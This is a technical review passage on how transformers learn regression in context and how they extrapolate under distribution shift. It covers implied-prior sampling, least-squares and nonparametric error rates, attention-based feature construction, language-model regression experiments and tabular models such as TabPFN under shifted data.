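Many studies compare a transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression and the finite-task predictor, which averages over memorised pretraining tasks. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) point out in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that identical predictions can come from different assumptions about the tasks. Suppose a prompt contains one example, with input (1, 1) and output 1. A Gaussian prior over tasks and a prior under which one coefficient is often zero both give the estimate (0.5, 0.5), although under the second prior the most likely tasks given this example are near (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the query (1, −1), both priors give a mean prediction of zero, but under the second the output is probably near 1 or −1.

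Their method recovers these assumptions by letting the transformer continue the prompt. It works in four steps:

- Draw a new random input.
- Draw its output from the probabilities that the transformer assigns, and add the pair to the prompt.
- Repeat this many times.
- Fit least squares to the completed sequence, which gives one sampled task vector.

If the order of the examples does not affect the probabilities a transformer assigns, a long sequence it generates behaves as if a single hidden task had produced it. Generating many such sequences from an empty prompt therefore samples the transformer's implied prior over tasks. Generating them from a given prompt samples its implied posterior, which is the distribution over tasks given the examples in that prompt.

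Aswadi and colleagues applied this to transformers trained on regression tasks in 8 dimensions. With 8 pretraining tasks, the implied prior concentrated on those tasks, and the posterior for a familiar prompt closely matched that of the finite-task predictor. As they increased the number of pretraining tasks, the posterior moved towards the ridge regression posterior. With 32 tasks, it first moved towards the ridge posterior during training, then towards the finite-task one.

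On an unfamiliar prompt, the 8-task model matched neither posterior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the model follows some other rule there or the method fails because the transformer's probabilities do depend on the order of the examples.

The same Bayesian description can fit different algorithms. A transformer could compute the ridge prediction with a closed formula or with gradient steps, and it would be Bayes-optimal for Gaussian tasks either way. Sampling can show which prior the predictions imply, but not how the layers calculate them.

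### Tests that would separate the explanations

A 2024 study cited in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) is evidence that trained transformers do not all converge on the same textbook algorithm. The study tested prompts altered to cause large errors. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers trained from different random starts, and between transformers and classical algorithms. If two models both computed least squares, an alteration that misled one would mislead the other in the same way.

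Three further experiments could narrow down the alternatives:

- Train the input-restricted transformer with much stronger weight decay. At the learning rate of Hill and colleagues, their decay of 10⁻⁶ would shrink an unused weight by only 0.005 per cent over 500,000 steps, while a decay of 0.1 would leave less than 1 per cent of it. If the transformer then matched projected least squares, untrained weights would explain why it had not done so before.
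- Double the inputs in Hagiwara's test prompts. The closed formula would still give the least squares line. Four gradient steps tuned to inputs of variance 1 would multiply the error in the slope by 81.
- Sample the implied prior of a transformer pretrained on task vectors from a subspace. If its predictions are Bayesian, the sampled tasks should lie in that subspace. This requires a model that outputs probabilities, whereas those of Hill and colleagues output a single number.

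## Nonlinear targets and pretrained language models

Adding x² as an input let least squares fit a parabola, and any other fixed functions of the inputs, called features, can be used in the same way. If φ(x) is the vector of features, the model y = aᵀφ(x) + ε is still linear in the coefficients a. The excess-risk identity and the large-sample trace formula therefore still hold with E_S[φφᵀ] and E_T[φφᵀ] in place of Σ_S and Σ_T, so the relevant spectrum is that of the features rather than the original inputs.

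Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the features are powers of x up to a chosen degree, and the true function is a polynomial of that degree. The table gives the excess risk of least squares for large n, first on the source and then at the single target input x = 2.

| Degree | On the source | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ²/n | 13σ²/n |
| 2 | 3σ²/n | 164σ²/n |
| 3 | 4σ²/n | 2,187σ²/n |
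| 4 | 5σ²/n | 29,785σ²/n |

The input has variance 1/3, but the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix for degree 4 is about 0.0033. This means some combination of the powers is almost zero between −1 and 1, so the data barely determine its coefficient, but the combination is large at 2.

Kernel regression is also linear in its features, of which there are often infinitely many, because its similarity function has the form k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). With a Gaussian kernel, similarity falls to zero with distance, so predictions far from the data also go to zero, whereas a linear kernel extends the fitted line. If the source data cover only a short interval, both kernels can fit them well and still give very different predictions outside that interval.

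### Regression without a fixed formula

Nonparametric regression assumes no formula for the true function f. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) assumes only that f is bounded and that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β, with β at most 1.

A natural estimate of f(x) averages the outputs of training points within some distance h. About n·p_S(x)·h^d points lie that close, where p_S is the source density. The variance is therefore of order 1/(n·p_S(x)·h^d), while the squared bias is of order h^(2β). The best h gives a squared error of order

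(n·p_S(x))^(−r), with r = 2β/(2β + d).

Averaging this over the target inputs leads to what Zamolodtchikov calls the transfer function, E_T[p_S(X)^(−γ)]. It is large when target inputs are often rare in the source. The integrability index γ* is the largest γ up to which the transfer function stays finite. Up to logarithmic factors, the excess risk then falls as n^(−min(γ*, r)). A nearest-neighbour method that varies the number of points it averages by location achieves this rate without needing γ* as an input. The paper's lower bounds show that no method can improve the rate for all pairs of distributions with the same index.

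For exponentially distributed inputs, γ* is the source mean divided by the target mean. The table uses one dimension, β = 1 and a source mean of 1.

| Target mean | γ* | Excess risk falls as | Extra data for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 4 | 1/4 | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |

A mild shift does not change how fast the error falls as data is added, but a larger shift makes it fall more slowly, however much data there is. If the true relation were a line, moving the target mean to 4 would raise the excess risk of least squares from 2σ²/n to 26σ²/n, but cutting that risk tenfold would still take ten times as much data.

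The index measures coverage, so it can be low even without a shift. For heavy-tailed Pareto distributions, it is α_T/(α_S + 1), where α_S and α_T are the source and target values of α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If both are 1, the index is 1/2, even though the source and target are the same.

Combining a few labelled target cases with a source sample can give a smaller error than either sample alone. With a target mean of 4, a million source cases and 1,000 target cases, the rates (without constants and logarithms) are 0.032 for the source sample, 0.010 for the target sample and 0.0046 for both together. The combined rate is lower because the source sample determines f where its inputs are dense and the target sample covers the tail. The theory requires the density to change slowly from place to place, which excludes Gaussian inputs.

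If the source density is zero on part of the target, the transfer function is infinite for every positive γ, so γ* is zero and the guarantee disappears. No other method could restore it. Suppose the source covers the interval from 0 to 1, and f may have any slope up to 1 in absolute value. Two possible functions are zero up to 1, after which one rises with slope 1 and the other falls with slope −1. They produce identical source data, but at x = 1.5 they differ by 1, so any prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25 for one of them. A linear model avoids this problem because two lines that agree between 0 and 1 agree everywhere.

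Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion for text. Their model inserts random synonyms into a prompt before predicting the next word, both in training and in use. This resembles a regression y = f(x + η), where noise η of up to 0.5 means that outputs at x = 1 give information about f at inputs up to 1.5. They prove that predictions extend to word sequences absent from training if either the model class or the perturbation satisfies suitable conditions. Without such conditions, the problem shown by the two candidate functions also arises for text.

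### Attention that builds its own features

*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention can compute features from the prompt and then do regression on them. The prompt matrix has spare rows of zeros. In the first layers, positional encodings let each attention head select particular columns and multiply their entries, while the ReLU function removes all other pairs. The heads compute exact powers, first x², then x³ and x⁴, and so on, so the number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the degree.

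A final linear attention layer then works as it does on ordinary inputs. If v(x) is the vector of powers and Σ its second-moment matrix in pretraining, the layer predicts

ŷ = ((1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ v(xᵢ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ v(x_query).

The same construction works for splines, which are polynomial pieces joined at fixed points. Two layers are enough for splines made of straight segments, and the features are better conditioned than high powers.

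For N examples per prompt and B pretraining prompts, Hsu and colleagues bound the expected squared error by terms of order 1/N and √(N/B), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for functions that are not exactly polynomials. The first term comes from estimating the function from N examples. The second comes from training the network on B prompts, and it grows with N because the construction needs more heads for longer prompts. The bound is informative only about rates, because its first term contains the squared inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is about 93,000 for degree 4.

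In experiments with polynomials of degree 4, the error fell roughly as 1/B, faster than the bound. Models with softmax attention did about as well as the ReLU model, and models with only linear attention improved more slowly. Keeping four heads at every prompt length gave similar scaling, so the growing number of heads is probably needed more for the proof than in practice.

All these tests used the pretraining distribution. The formula implies errors under shift, because the weights store Σ⁻¹ from pretraining and the features of a shifted prompt have a different second-moment matrix. Suppose pretraining inputs were spread between −1 and 1, and a long prompt has examples of y = x² with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The layer then predicts 0.14 − 0.17x², a parabola that opens downward instead of upward, even though every input lies within the pretraining range. In a linear task, halving the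 inputs would only reduce the predicted slope to a quarter of its correct value. Nobody has yet measured whether trained models of this kind make the same error.

### Attention that looks up matching examples

A softmax layer can also predict without doing regression. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), every pretraining input is one of K perpendicular unit vectors, and each vector appears equally often in the prompt. The trained layer finds the examples whose input is identical to the query and returns their output. At test time, the inputs come from another set of K perpendicular vectors.

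The paper's formula for the attention weights allows a comparison with linear attention. The table uses K = 4 in eight dimensions, as in one of the paper's simulations. Each test vector is a pretraining vector tilted out of the pretraining subspace in its own perpendicular direction. The linear layer is pretrained on long prompts and has zero weights outside that subspace. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

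| Tilt | Squared error, softmax layer | Squared error, linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 90° | 0.75 | 1 |

At 90 degrees, the softmax layer gives every example the same weight and returns the average output, while the linear layer returns zero. Both fail because their learned weights contain no information about the new directions.

When the test vectors span the same space as the pretraining vectors, the linear layer predicts correctly for any rotation, but the softmax layer fails if the query points in the average direction of the pretraining vectors. That direction has the same inner product with all of them, so it does not distinguish them, and training leaves it out of the attention scores.

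Deng and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge how pairs of sentences from fiction relate in meaning. On three of four other genres, the error rose as the text became less similar to fiction, and on the fourth it stayed about the same. On a more distant dataset, the error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern they compare with the effect of large rotations in their theory. These experiments only weakly support the theory, because BERT learned the task by changing its weights rather than from examples in a prompt.

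### What language prompts change

Several assumptions of the linear theory fail for ordinary prompts:

- The inputs are Gaussian. Words are discrete, and the internal vectors that represent them need not have the fourth moments from which Zhang, Frei and Bartlett calculated Γ.
- Training minimises squared error. Language models learn to assign probabilities to the next token, a word or part of one. If 0 and 10 are equally likely answers, squared error favours 5, while a well-trained language model gives each answer half the probability and writes one of them.
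- The model has one attention layer. Language models have dozens, with other components between them, and depth alone already changed how linear models respond to rescaled inputs.
- The examples are independent and their order is irrelevant. *The Illusion of Replacement* notes that the positional encodings and one-directional attention of most language models make their output depend on order. It also describes a study in which changing only how a text prompt described a graph moved accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

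Lampinen and colleagues point to experiments in which language models solved tasks accurately even though the example answers in the prompt were random. In the linear theory, random outputs make the average product of output and input close to zero, so the layer would predict roughly zero. The language models were probably using the examples to recognise a task they already knew.

### Measurements on language models

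Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe a direct test of the linear theory. The test gives TinyLlama, an open 1.1-billion-parameter language model, examples of random linear functions and compares its errors with those of one gradient step and of GD++. It then replaces the linear functions with sine waves. They report no results from this test, so it remains unknown whether TinyLlama follows either algorithm. Their results for commercial models concern classification, where gpt-4o-mini often labelled the query correctly but recovered hidden labels of the examples less reliably. Neither dimension nor prompt length had a consistent effect.

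*Elicitation Matters* (2026) comes closer to testing extrapolation. It compares a language model's predictions for inputs between −5 and 5 with its predictions for much larger ones. For linear functions, the predictions broadly continued the trend. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a distant query does no harm if the examples are familiar. A language model also writes numbers as digits, so its predictions have no fixed maximum size, unlike those of a GPT-2 regression model. The comparison is qualitative, and a model can continue a visible trend without using least squares.

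Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) made more precise measurements, without a distribution shift, in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of smooth or rough random functions drawn from Gaussian processes, for which the best predictor is known. The models' errors approached that predictor's as the number of examples grew, and the two larger models did better than the smallest.

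The other benchmark in this study, copying the output of the nearest example, is easy to beat. With the stated variances of 0.001 for both the function and the noise, predicting zero everywhere is at least as good as copying. Even predicting the function perfectly would give an average absolute error only about 30 per cent lower than predicting zero, so coming close to the best predictor is less impressive than it sounds.

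Akata and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were most probable under kernels for rough functions. However, so were predictions from a smooth Gaussian process, because rough kernels allow a wider range of values. After a correction, the preference for the roughest kernel disappeared in some cases, but a preference for functions that change over short distances remained.

Variable names in the prompt give language models information that the linear theory leaves out. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compares five language models with three supervised methods on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples, the median language model explained more of the variance than the median supervised method on 19 of the datasets, but with 100 examples it did so on only 10. In a regression on flats, for example, the word "price" suggests that the coefficient of floor area is positive,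 so the model does not start from a prior centred on zero.

Memorised data could produce a similar advantage, and *The Illusion of Replacement* warns that it may explain some few-shot results on tables. But with five examples, the language models did better by a measure of relative error on all 20 datasets, including six that appeared after their training data ended. Prior knowledge can still mislead the models under concept shift if the names suggest a relation that no longer holds. This experiment did not test that case.

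### Transformers pretrained on tables

Some transformers are trained specifically to predict from tables of numbers. One of them, TabPFN, takes a whole training table as its prompt and predicts the missing outputs of new rows. Its second version was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables, whose columns depend on one another through random neural networks and decision trees (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *TabPFN*). The model approximates the Bayesian prediction under the prior that generated these tables.

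In theory, such a model needs no correction for covariate shift if the inputs alone carry no information about the rule, because the Bayesian prediction at x depends on the examples and the prior, not on how often x occurs in the target distribution. But in pretraining, the examples and queries in each table come from the same distribution, so the model gets little training on queries that are far from its examples.

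Zhang, Tan and colleagues repeated Wang's pseudo-label simulations with 500 to 1,100 source samples. Without any target inputs, TabPFN predicted better than the pseudo-label method for four of the five functions. For those four functions, with at least 800 source samples, it also matched or beat kernel ridge regression whose penalty was chosen using the true function.

They also created shifts in two real datasets by resampling test rows with unequal probabilities. The table gives squared errors.

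| Dataset and shift | TabPFN | Boosted trees | Weighted boosted trees | Kernel ridge, tuned on test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise, first | 3.1 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Airfoil noise, second | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Concrete strength, first | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 47.5 |
| Concrete strength, second | 5.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 61.1 |

Kernel ridge regression did not come close to TabPFN even when its penalty was chosen using the test labels, so TabPFN probably does better because it fits these functions better, not because it is especially robust to the shift. The results do not include the error on unshifted test rows, so they do not show how much the shift increased the error. The source covers the target in both the simulations and the real data, so these experiments do not test extrapolation.

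Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) studied natural shifts in classification in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. In one shift, the models were given data on voters from outside the American South and had to predict turnout in the South. For nine tabular models on three datasets, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest losses under a shift in household poverty. Models that performed better on the source data also tended to perform better on the target data.

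Loza and colleagues conclude that every model became worse under shift, although some of the gaps they report show better performance under shift. Their comparison of real and synthetic pretraining is also unreliable, because they count TabPFN's second version and Google's TabFM as pretrained on real data. Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe TabPFN's second version as trained on synthetic tables, and Loza and colleagues themselves say the same of TabFM.

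Accuracy losses can be much larger on other data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests TabPFN v2.5 and a similar model, TabICL v2, on 14 shifted datasets, half of which use features computed from images or text by other pretrained models. It classifies the resulting losses as anything from benign to catastrophic. Small losses on a few benchmarks therefore do not show that the same model will lose little accuracy under a new shift.
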